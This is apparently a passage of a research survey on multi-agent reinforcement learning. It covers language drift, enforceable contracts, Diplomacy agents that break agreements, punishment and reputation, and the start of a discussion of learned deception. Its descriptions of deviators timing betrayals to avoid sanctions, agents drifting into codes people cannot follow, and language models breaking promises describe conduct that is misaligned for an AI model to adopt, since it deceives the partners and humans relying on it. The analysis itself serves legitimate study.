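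### Why reward training changes an agent's English

Agents that learn together can keep changing the language they started with, which researchers call language drift. In a typical negotiation, reward depends on the deal and not on grammar, so a strange message gets the same reward as a clear one if the partner responds the same way. When both agents learn, the partner can adapt to the strange message, and neither has an incentive to return to ordinary English.

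Lewis and colleagues limited drift from human language by keeping the practice partner fixed and mixing in imitation updates. The agent still had no incentive to use words as people do when the fixed partner would respond to other wording.

Reward training changed the agent's language only slightly, as measured by how well it could predict human messages. Before the training, the agent was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had been choosing between 5.47 equally likely words. Afterwards, the figure was 5.86.

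In another test, Lewis and colleagues ranked 2,083 human messages by how strongly the agent preferred each one. The message a person had sent ranked about 522nd on average for the imitation model and 518th after reward training, but 844th when the imitation model planned ahead with rollouts. Rollouts do not change the network, so that difference came from how the agent chose its messages. They point out that a less human-like choice may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

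### The "secret language" of 2017

The drift became famous when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down bots for inventing their own language. According to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), the bots produced phrases such as "i i can i i i everything else" because they had no incentive to stick to English. Facebook's researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued.

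Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected to the coverage at the time (Georgia Tech, *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment*, 2017).

Kahn translates the phrase as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" and says the bots adopted their shorthand because it was efficient. That is possible, but one translated phrase is weak evidence. Repeated words can also be a by-product of training, like the messages that Lowe and colleagues found had almost no effect. To show that the repetitions stood for numbers, someone would have to change how often a word appeared and see whether the partner expected a different deal.

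Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn argues that this had a different cause. The models behind those agents were no longer learning, so rewards on the site could not have shaped their language. They were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts from their training data. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. A researcher linked two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

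### Keeping words tied to their meanings

Agents can write grammatical English and still change what the words mean. Lazaridou and Baroni describe how Havrylov and Titov used a model of English text to keep agents' messages fluent. Nothing in this method stopped the agents from using "dogs" to mean cats. Lee, Cho and Kiela addressed this by also training their agents to describe pictures with human captions, which tied the words to their usual meanings.

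Lu and colleagues trained agents in generations. The first generation learned from human language and then from reward, and each later generation began by learning from messages the previous one produced. The idea comes from research on how human languages change as new learners acquire them.

Starting with a language model already trained on English also reduces drift in grammar and word meanings, but agents can still come to understand whole sentences differently from people. In one picture game, agents used "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, which a person would not have inferred. If a similar shift in a negotiation made "I'll take the books" mean all the books and the hat, a person would read the sentence easily but agree to the wrong deal.

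Results from larger language models suggest that agents can train together without losing the ability to communicate with outsiders. After such training, the models of Liao, Tomlin and Klein also did better with people, and those of Wang, Cai and colleagues nearly always reached deals with unfamiliar models. Both results would be hard to explain if the agents had developed private codes. But a high rate of agreement is only indirect evidence that the language stayed readable, since it doesn't show that each word kept its usual meaning.

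Heavier use of reinforcement learning could change this. Kahn predicts that agents that learn continuously while cooperating with similar agents might develop private codes that people would struggle to follow. A reward that depends only on whether two agents understand each other gives them no reason to stay understandable to anyone else.

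## Do binding contracts lead learning agents to better joint actions?

Binding contracts can make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents, and learning agents have used them to reach better joint actions in small simulated games. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, where agreements were not enforced, language models often agreed on purchases and then made different ones. A contract can prevent this by attaching payments to actions or by fixing the actions. In most of the experiments with contracts, however, the designers chose the kinds of terms that agents could agree on, and the simulation enforced them.

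### Making defection cost something

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 2.

| Joint action | A and B without contract | A and B with contract |
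|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only B defects | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Only A defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A now earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by cooperating in both cases, and so does B. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both agents have good reason to sign, since without the contract they would each earn 1.

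The contract works because it applies to both agents. If only A promises to pay B 2 for cooperating, B cooperates, but A still does better by defecting, which earns it 2 instead of 1. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation between language models, cites Jackson and Wilkie's more general result that side payments that players promise unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

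### One agent proposes and the others can refuse

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended such contracts to Markov games. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract θ. If any other agent refuses, they play the original game. If all accept, agent i's reward for joint action a in state s becomes

Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

where the transfers θᵢ add up to zero across the agents. The contract can also include a payment on signing. Agents remain free to take any action, but the environment makes the transfers automatically, so nobody can avoid paying.

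Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, including states that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening to refuse a job even under a contract that makes the job worthwhile.

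The theorem requires that every agent observes the full state and that only one agent makes proposals. Contracts must also be able to set a separate transfer for each combination of state and joint action, with transfers as large as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. This is the largest total discounted reward an agent could earn in the whole game, or 100 if R is 1 and γ is 0.99.

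The proof starts from what the proposer can gain. Let W be the highest possible total reward and Vⱼ what agent j earns without a contract. Agent j refuses any contract that is worth less to it than Vⱼ, so the proposer can earn at most

W − Σⱼ Vⱼ

with the sum running over the other agents. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that heavily fines anyone who departs from the best joint policy and uses signing payments to bring each other agent down to Vⱼ. A contract with a lower total would leave less for the proposer. A self-interested proposer therefore chooses one that maximises the total.

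In the example, W is 6 and B earns 1 without a contract. A can propose a contract that combines the fine for defecting with a signing payment of 2 from B to A. Both then cooperate, and A ends up with 5 and B with 1. B gains nothing by accepting, so it may refuse, but A can then get it to accept by lowering the signing payment slightly.

The proposer therefore gets the whole gain, by the same argument that guarantees the highest total. The Nash bargaining solution would be (3, 3), while (5, 1) has a Nash product of zero. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers could limit the transfers, but this may rule out the contracts that produce the highest total.

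Giving several agents the right to propose contracts can also lower their total reward. In one counterexample, two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, and the first keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and the second defects. It therefore proposes a contract for that outcome, which gives the two agents a total reward of −3 per round, whereas mutual cooperation would give them −2.

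### Learning to respond before learning to propose

The theorem describes equilibria, but learning agents still have to find them. A good contract can look bad early in training because the agents haven't yet learned to act under it, much as the best action in the climbing game looks bad while partners are exploring.

Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA, deals with this by separating the two tasks. For the first 90% of training, it imposes random contracts so that the agents learn to act under each. It then freezes those policies and trains the agents only to propose, accept and refuse contracts. In this phase, a contract needs consent only from the proposer and at most two randomly drawn agents, because contracts that need everyone's approval are harder to explore.

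The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games.

| Game | Conflict | What the contract sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting helps the agent and hurts the group | Payment for defecting |
| Public goods | Investments return 20% to the group but lose money for the investor | Payment for investing less than the maximum |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly when few are left | Payment for eating apples in sparse areas |
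| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing | Reward for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance behind them | Payment for letting the ambulance go ahead |

They compared contracts with training each agent separately on its own reward, and with "gifting", which lets agents hand over reward at any step. They also trained a single program to control all the agents and maximise their total reward.

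In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of all three sizes learned to cooperate fully when they had contracts. Agents without contracts did far worse, even when they could give gifts. An agent that can decide later whether to reward its partner does better by keeping the reward, so the possibility of a gift gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

In Harvest and Cleanup, ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts sometimes failed, whereas MOCA almost always matched or beat the single controlling program. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separately trained agents did best because they had enough room to avoid each other. MOCA also did worse than ordinary contract training in the public goods game, especially with more agents.

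No contract can raise the agents' total reward above what the best joint policy yields. When MOCA beat the controlling program, it was because that program had not found the best policy among so many joint actions.

The agents also had less to learn than readers might infer from the results. In Cleanup, the designers had already decided that agents could pay each other for removing waste. The agents only had to learn how much to offer per piece (from 0 to 0.2), whether to accept, and how to act under the contract.

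### Committing to actions

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lets agents commit to actions without changing the rewards. At each step of its Markov Commitment Game, every agent proposes an action for itself. All agents see the combined proposal and decide whether to commit to it. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If anyone refuses, all agents choose their actions freely.

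In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can safely propose cooperation because it can reject the combined proposal if its partner proposes to defect. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so learning agents can still get stuck there.

An agent's best proposal depends on how it affects the other agent's consent. Suppose that B proposes to cooperate, that A is willing to commit, and that both defect if no commitment results. If B commits with probability q, A can expect

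- 3q + 1 × (1 − q) if it proposes to cooperate
- 4q + 1 × (1 − q) if it proposes to defect.

B has good reason to reject a proposal to defect, so the probability q that B commits depends on what A proposes. If q is 0.9 when A proposes cooperation and 0.1 when A proposes defection, proposing cooperation is worth 2.8 to A and proposing defection is worth 1.3. If A instead treats q as fixed, proposing defection always looks better.

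An ordinary learner finds out how its partner responds to proposals only by having them refused, while the partner's policy keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues' method also calculates how a change in an agent's proposal would alter each partner's probability of committing, using either the partners' actual policies or estimates based on their behaviour. With estimates, training in the prisoner's dilemma fluctuated more but still led to cooperation.

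In some versions, Zhu and colleagues also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely would. The penalty steers agents towards acceptable deals, but agents trained with it are not strictly self-interested, because they no longer learn what to propose from their own reward alone.

In a grid game, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares. At every step, an agent earns 1 point for each square it has advanced and loses 2 for each square the other agent has advanced. If both advance all the way, each loses 3 points per step. The agents learned to commit to staying on their starting squares, which earns them 0, while agents trained by the comparison methods did not learn to cooperate.

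Another game shows why the length of a commitment can matter. Both agents earn 0 if they choose the same action, and otherwise one earns 2 and the other loses 1. No agent gains by committing to the losing action for a single step. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 per step.

The other methods did not use the stages of proposing and committing, and those stages could account for much of the difference. These comparisons therefore don't show how much the learning method contributed.

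The researchers also tested larger groups of agents on a public goods game in which contributions grow by half. These agents trained with the penalty for harmful proposals.

| Agents | Proposals accepted | Total reward | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

The last column assumes that the group shares the proceeds equally. Zhu and colleagues omit this division from their formula, but their totals make sense only if it is included.

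Some agents free-ride despite the near-perfect acceptance rate. Each full contribution adds 0.5 to the total, so the total for five agents corresponds to four contributors. Each of them would gain 1.5 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.2, while the fifth agent would gain 1.2 without contributing. With only three contributors, each would lose 0.1 and have reason to refuse. The total for ten agents corresponds to about seven contributors, again the smallest number at which contributors gain. The agents appear to have learned to free-ride as far as the others would accept.

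### Payments or promised actions?

Agents can promise actions without a common currency, but self-interested agents accept such promises only if each gains in its own reward. Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that no agent would ever promise to clean the river in Cleanup. That conclusion seems too strong if agents can commit to taking turns. Turn-taking would not help the ambulance, however, because the cars always lose time by letting it pass and it can offer them only payment.

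Contracts that specify actions can become very long, because they may need a term for every joint action in every state. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler agreement, in which agents agree before play begins to share a fixed proportion of their rewards. The researchers calculated the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice.

Suppose A and B each keep a share s of their reward in the prisoner's dilemma above and give the rest to the other. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. If B defects, A earns 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so the agents need to give away only slightly more than a quarter of their rewards.

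This agreement doesn't require anyone to define or detect defection, but who shares with whom can matter. In a version with three agents, each agent's cooperation benefits only one of the others. Each agent can keep at most 3/5 if everyone shares equally with both partners, but 3/4 if each shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it.

Sharing can also produce a split that one agent could dispute. If all of A's payoffs are tripled, mutual cooperation earns A 9 and B 3. One agreement that Willis and colleagues calculate leaves both with 6, though A arguably deserves more.

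Willis and colleagues calculated these shares for games with known payoffs and did not train agents to negotiate them. Self-interested agents might not always sign a contract. In the game of chicken, where the worst outcome occurs when neither side gives way, an agent that expects its opponent to give way has no reason to offer the opponent a share.

### Who enforces the contract, and who writes it?

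In the experiments, the simulation enforced contracts reliably and at no cost by transferring rewards or carrying out actions. Outside a simulation, contracts need another means of enforcement. Willis and colleagues suggest courts, blockchain programs that run automatically when their conditions are met, and software agents that inspect each other's code before acting. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave cases out and are expensive to enforce, mediators may pursue their own interests, and code can change after inspection. If enforcement fails, agents can break their contracts, as they can in some versions of Diplomacy.

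The choice of possible terms can also determine whether agents cooperate at all. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the contracts for each game by hand. When Zhu and colleagues tested MOCA without hand-made terms, its agents found no acceptable contract and ended up defecting. The game was the same two-player prisoner's dilemma in which MOCA had led to full cooperation, except for a constant added to every payoff.

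Language models can write their own contract terms. In *CoopEval*, each model drafts a contract, and the group picks one by approval voting. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiate contracts before a trading game, and a model that can't make a promised transfer scores 0. The experimenters still enforce the contracts.

Simple contracts don't necessarily protect the weaker side. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) studies contracts that set only the fraction of its reward that one agent gives another for advice. Even these contracts allow the adviser to extract additional surplus.

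### When nobody can see the actions

A contract can fine a defector only if someone can tell who defected. Christoffersen and colleagues show that no one has to observe the agents' actions if the next state always reveals which agent departed from the agreed policy. The contract can then depend only on the current state and the next one, which makes it much shorter.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which a principal can't see an agent's actions and pays it according to outcomes. The outcome is often only weak evidence of what the agent did. The payments can't be negative, a restriction called limited liability.

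Suppose A wants B to clean a river, which costs B 1. The river ends up clean with probability 0.8 if B works and 0.4 if it doesn't. If A pays B an amount t whenever the river is clean, B will work only if

0.8t − 1 ≥ 0.4t

so t must be at least 2.5. A then pays 2 on average for work that costs B only 1.

Some worthwhile work will therefore not happen. B's work raises the chance of a clean river by 0.4, so the pair gains if a clean river is worth more than 2.5 to A. But A gains by paying for the work only if a clean river is worth more than 5. B could close this gap by paying A a fee of 1 for signing, which Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts would allow, but limited liability rules this out.

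*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the model to tasks with many steps, in which the principal offers a contract in each state. If the agent plans ahead, a principal that bases its payments only on the current state can't achieve its best possible result, according to *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024). The principal may also have to take earlier outcomes into account.

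## What happens when agents can break their agreements?

Agents that can break their agreements often gain by doing so, at least until other agents retaliate. The most detailed evidence comes from Diplomacy, where Kramár and colleagues first made agreements binding and then let some agents break them. The best of these deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. But when the other six players all punished agents for breaking agreements, the most successful deviator the researchers found kept nearly all of its agreements.

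### A game that runs on promises

Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls the armies and fleets of one European power. The map has 34 supply centres. Each centre lets its owner maintain one unit, and a player who holds 18 wins. All units are equally strong, only one can occupy a province, and there are no dice. If two units try to enter the same province, neither gets in unless one has more support from neighbouring units.

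In an example from Bachrach and Kramár's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), a red army in Burgundy and a blue one in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a red unit in Picardy supports the army from Burgundy, that army takes Paris. The supporting unit can also belong to a different player, so two allies can take provinces that neither could take alone.

Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so a player who has promised support can order an attack instead, and the ally finds out too late to respond that turn.

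Kramár and colleagues took agents built for a version of the game without communication and gave them a way to negotiate. The agents' policy network generates possible moves, and their value network estimates each player's chance of winning from any position.

### What the agents can agree on

A contract between agents i and j is a pair of sets

D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ contains the actions that i may take next turn and Rⱼ those that j may take. For example, a contract might require Red to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and forbid it to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green has to move from Brest to Gascony. Each contract covers one turn.

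Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, agents can agree only on peace. Each agent decides whether to propose peace to each of the other six, and two agents have a deal only if both propose it. Peace rules out moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, and helping anyone else do so. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every move that two agents will make next turn. Each agent first proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from the up to twelve it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so each agent can have at most one deal per turn. If both would accept either of the two contracts proposed between them but prefer different ones, the software picks one at random. An agent that demands too much risks losing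 its partner to another agent's offer.

### How an agent values a contract

To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it. In each simulation, it draws an action for every player from the policy network and works out the resulting position. Agent i then estimates its chance of winning as

(1/M) × Σₘ Vᵢ(T(s, aₘ))

where M is the number of simulations, s is the current position, aₘ is the joint action in simulation m, T(s, aₘ) is the position it leads to, and Vᵢ is the value network's estimate for agent i.

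When simulating a contract, the agent gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and scales up the others. Suppose the policy network gives Red a 50% chance of attacking Green, a 30% chance of staying put and a 20% chance of moving elsewhere. Under a peace contract, these chances become 0%, 60% and 40%. The agent proposes peace if it estimates that it is more likely to win with the contract than without it. It doesn't consider whether the other agent would benefit, since that agent makes its own decision.

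An agent can't test every contract that fixes both agents' moves, so it samples candidate moves for itself and its partner, keeps the most promising, and scores each combination by multiplying the two agents' gains in their chances of winning (the Nash product).

As with the book, the hat and the ball, an offer from someone else can change which deal has the highest Nash product. The agents therefore estimate each player's alternatives by simulating everyone's negotiations. They find the best deal for each pair of players, update what each player could get elsewhere, and repeat. To choose a contract, an agent compares the ones with the highest Nash product for each possible partner and usually picks the one that is best for itself.

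### The value of talking when agreements bind

In games with binding contracts, the researchers mixed one to six negotiating agents with silent ones that used the same networks, and measured each kind's win rate over 10,000 games. Negotiators won up to 56% more often than silent agents when they used peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often when the contracts fixed both agents' moves. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each then had more possible partners.

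The larger ratio mostly shows how badly a player does when everyone else can make deals. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, and every game has a single winner, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. If all seven were equally strong, each would win about 14.3%.

The results also don't show which protocol is better, since the researchers tested each with a different kind of contract. They acknowledge that contracts other than peace might have produced stronger play under Mutual Proposal.

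### What a deviator gains

Kramár and colleagues then removed enforcement and introduced two kinds of deviator. Both negotiate exactly as the honest agents do but move differently afterwards.

A simple deviator chooses its move as if it had no contract, so it doesn't use the contract to predict what its partner will do. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and compares the best move it can find with the best move the contract allows. If the forbidden move looks even slightly better, it breaks the contract.

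The experiments covered every mix from one deviator and six honest agents to six deviators and one honest agent. Even simple deviators won clearly more often than honest agents, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often. An honest agent limits its own moves, and it plans as if its partner will do the same, so it may leave a border undefended. The deviator benefits from this restraint without limiting its own moves.

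The honest agents were also unusually easy to exploit. They treated every contract as binding and had no way to react when a partner broke one, so a deviator could betray the same partner turn after turn. Agents can also have an incentive to break agreements outside war games. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), when pledges were not binding, an agent that reduced its effort gained at the others' expense.

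### Refusing to deal, and hitting back

The researchers next gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Binary negotiators stop making deals with any agent that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning agents also try to make the deviator lose. After agent j breaks a contract with agent i, agent i chooses the move that maximises

Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning after that move. The number α sets how much the agent cares about hurting the deviator, and the researchers set it to 1. Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another would give them 18% and 15%. The differences are −5 and 3, so the agent picks the second move. It gives up 2 points of its own chance to cost the deviator 10.

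Both kinds of agent respond only to agents that broke a contract with them, and they keep up the response until the game ends. Neither kind ever breaks a contract itself. If no other agent does either, both kinds play exactly like the original negotiators and keep all the benefits of making deals.

| Response to a broken contract | Results of conditional deviators |
|---|---|
| None | They won two to three times as often as honest agents |
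| Stop dealing with the deviator | Their advantage shrank or disappeared, but they could still win more often when few agents responded this way |
| Lower the deviator's chance of winning | They won much less often when sanctioning agents were in the majority |

With seven players, sanctions made deviation a losing strategy when at most three players deviated. A lone deviator that betrays several partners may soon have all of them working against it. When more players deviate, each sanctioning agent may have to fight several opponents at once.

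### A deviator that waits

Conditional deviators do badly against sanctions partly because they break contracts early, for small gains, and then suffer retaliation for the rest of the game. The researchers therefore built a learned deviator that keeps its contracts until a good opportunity arises. It breaks one only when the immediate gain in its chance of winning is above one threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another.

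The agent measures that danger as

min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

where i is the deviator and j is the strongest of its current contract partners. If that partner has only a 5% chance of winning, the danger is at most 0.05, because a weak partner can do little harm. The danger is also low if the partner is dominant. With chances of 30% for the deviator and 60% for the partner, it is 0.10. Such a partner already has good reason to hold back its closest rival, so betraying it makes less difference. If both have a 30% chance, the danger is 0.30, and the deviator has more reason to wait.

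The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents. These are the results for the best pair under each protocol.

| Measure | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a broken contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a broken contract | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
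| How much more often it won overall than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An advantage of 1.7% amounts to about two extra wins in 1,000 games, and it might be luck. Kramár and colleagues tested each pair of thresholds in more than 40,000 games, but chance can easily produce a difference this small in a sample of about that size. Choosing the best of many pairs makes a lucky result more likely.

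The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract. However, it waited for favourable positions before breaking a contract and might have won many of those games anyway, so the win rate doesn't measure how much breaking the contract helped.

Human players sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest the rules may explain the similarity, since Diplomacy rewards betrayal when the victim cannot respond.

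### Why the punishment might not last

If the agents could keep learning, they might gradually stop punishing deviators. Kramár and colleagues examined this possibility and concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium.

A sanctioning agent could gain slightly by breaking a contract late in the game, as the learned deviator did. It could also gain by no longer punishing others, because punishing them lowers its own chance of winning, and does so more when there are more deviators. If enough agents stopped punishing, breaking contracts would become advantageous again.

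Players who punish nobody also share the benefits. In the example above, the sanctioning agent gave up 2 points and the deviator lost 10, so the other five players gained 12 points between them without giving up any. Each player would therefore prefer someone else to do the punishing.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes one possible remedy, a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. This gives agents a reason to punish, but some must still accept a loss to carry out the extra punishment.

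Repeated play could help too. The threat of future retaliation can make cooperation fully stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a single game of Diplomacy that threat weakens as the end approaches. Kramár and colleagues suggest having agents play several games against the same opponents or keep track of each other's reputations.

### How little the deviator had learned

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train these agents to play Diplomacy, but not to negotiate, break contracts or punish deviators. The policy and value networks first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning in games without negotiation. After that, the networks were not trained further. Even the "learned" deviator learned only its two thresholds, which the researchers found by trying combinations.

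The 99.8% figure is therefore the honesty of the best deviator within a narrow family. After this deviator breaks its first contract, it breaks contracts from then on whenever it expects to gain, so it can't betray one ally and then deal honestly with the rest. An agent with more freedom to learn might find betrayals that gain it more, and sanctioning agents with the same freedom might find better defences.

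The frozen value network probably also made conditional deviators break contracts too readily. It had learned from games in which agents couldn't make contracts, so its estimates couldn't account for retaliation after a contract was broken. The learned deviator's thresholds partly make up for this.

The agents also exchanged only formal contracts, unlike CICERO, a Diplomacy program from the same year that negotiated with people in English. Promises in ordinary language are harder to check. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played France in eight games each, and GPT-4o was used to identify their promises and judge whether they had kept them. The models most often broke promises about attacks and support. Larger models were not clearly more or less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises and Kimi K2 the largest, though eight games per model is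 a small sample.

Language models also break promises in games with only one round, according to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), in which models publicly announced their actions before choosing them. Nobody can retaliate later in such games, so a self-interested model has no reason to keep a promise that lowers its payoff.

### Can agents learn whom to punish?

In later experiments, agents learn parts of punishment and reputation from reward. These agents make no explicit agreements, so defection here means harming others for one's own gain.

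Giving agents an action that punishes others is often not enough, because punishing lowers the punisher's reward immediately, while the benefits come later and go partly to others. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave such an action to several existing learning methods, and most failed to use it effectively.

In one method, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The agent then uses a hand-written rule to decide whether to punish. Under this rule, it imposes larger penalties for more harmful actions and punishes less often if earlier punishments did not reduce defection.

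The researchers tested this in a public goods game with five agents. Each can put 1 into a pool, which triples before the group splits it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so contributing costs it 0.4. If each of the other four agents imposes a penalty δ on anyone who doesn't contribute, contributing pays when

4δ > 0.4

so the penalty must be above 0.1. In practice, the agents needed more than that. They cooperated fully at a penalty of 0.3 regardless of the tested cost to the punisher, but at 0.2 only if punishing cost at most 0.4.

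Learning to recognise harmful actions was essential. In a game where two agents collect coins, their combined reward was 24.6 when a trained network identified these actions and 0.01 when a random one did. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference when the agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. It mattered against opponents that kept defecting, because an agent without this adjustment kept punishing them to no effect, which reduced its own reward.

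Because the hand-written rule made the decision, agents could not choose to stop punishing and avoid the losses it caused them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-interested agents would keep punishing if they could stop. The incentive to stop punishing is what made the Diplomacy population unstable.

Agents can also learn from each other which behaviour to punish. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a model in which each agent learns what its group accepts by observing public punishments. The designers gave the agents a motivation to punish what the others punish. But when Tang and colleagues tried the model in the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

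### Learning whom to trust

Reputation can deter defection more widely than personal retaliation, because an agent that mistreats one partner may lose the cooperation of others. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to rate their neighbours, and these ratings change the neighbours' rewards. As the agents learned to assign ratings, cooperation began to bring higher rewards than defection.

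However, the designers built in the rule that connects ratings to rewards. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that this rule also magnifies losses. In their version, an agent that gives up 0.3 to help another and gets nothing back loses the full 0.3 if its reputation is 1, but only 0.15 if its reputation is 0. Agents with good reputations therefore lose more when others exploit them.

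Song and colleagues instead let agents learn how to rate others and how to use the ratings. Ten agents meet in random pairs, and in the main version of the game an agent can give up 0.3 in reward to give its partner 0.5. Each agent keeps a rating from −1 to 1 for every other agent and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. It updates each rating using its neighbours' ratings and its own last two meetings with the agent being rated.

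Agents reportedly learn this entirely from the game's rewards, but training also includes a term that pulls each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average. This makes it easier for a group to develop a common standard.

In an easier version, where helping reduced an agent's reward by only 0.1, these agents cooperated more than agents trained with the earlier reputation method. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Cooperation fell sharply without the neighbours' ratings and never developed when agents could not learn from their own meetings.

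One trained agent could also lead a group to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected. In one test, the agent joined nine others that helped only partners with ratings above 0.5. It cooperated, which raised its rating above that level, and the others began to help it. It then rated them more highly and shared those ratings, so they began to help each other.

However, good reputations did not make the agents consistently fair. A trained agent helped partners that cooperated unconditionally slightly less than it helped partners whose cooperation depended on its reputation.

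The standards the agents developed also differed from the usual human-designed rule of helping those who have helped. When all ten agents could share ratings, they tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to help those they had previously defected against. This resembles taking turns more than punishing defectors, and it gives little indication of how the agents would treat a partner that broke a promise.

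## Do agents trained for reward learn to deceive?

Agents trained for reward mislead their partners, but it is hard to show that they learned to do so because it increases their reward. The deviators in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments broke contracts by following rules that the researchers wrote. In other experiments, agents asked for things they did not want, misstated their limits and gave false excuses without being given such rules. People do all of this when they bargain, so agents that learned from human conversations may have copied it.

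### What would count as deception?

Deceiving someone usually means making them believe something false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) lists objections philosophers have raised to this definition. The definition covers honest mistakes, so some philosophers add that the deceiver must intend to create the false belief and know that it is false. Others extend the definition to staying silent when one could correct a false belief.

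Intent is difficult to establish in a neural network, so Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, leave it out of their definition of deception. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. Under this definition, an agent that keeps copying misleading phrases can count as deceptive even if it never learned that misleading people leads to reward.

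To show that an agent learned to deceive, researchers need evidence that its messages gave its partner a false impression, that the partner acted on it, and that the agent earned more reward than it would have with honest messages. Under definitions that require intent, they also have to show that the agent was relying on the false impression when it chose the message.

The evidence needed also depends on what the agent misleads its partner about. A negotiator that demands an item it doesn't want is bluffing about its preferences, but a demand isn't a statement, so it can't be false. A buyer with $56 that claims it can't pay more than $30 is lying about a fact, and experimenters can check the claim because they set the budget. Promises are harder to judge because a broken promise was a lie only if the sender never meant to keep it. Experimenters therefore have to find out what the sender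 was planning when it made the promise.

### The worthless books

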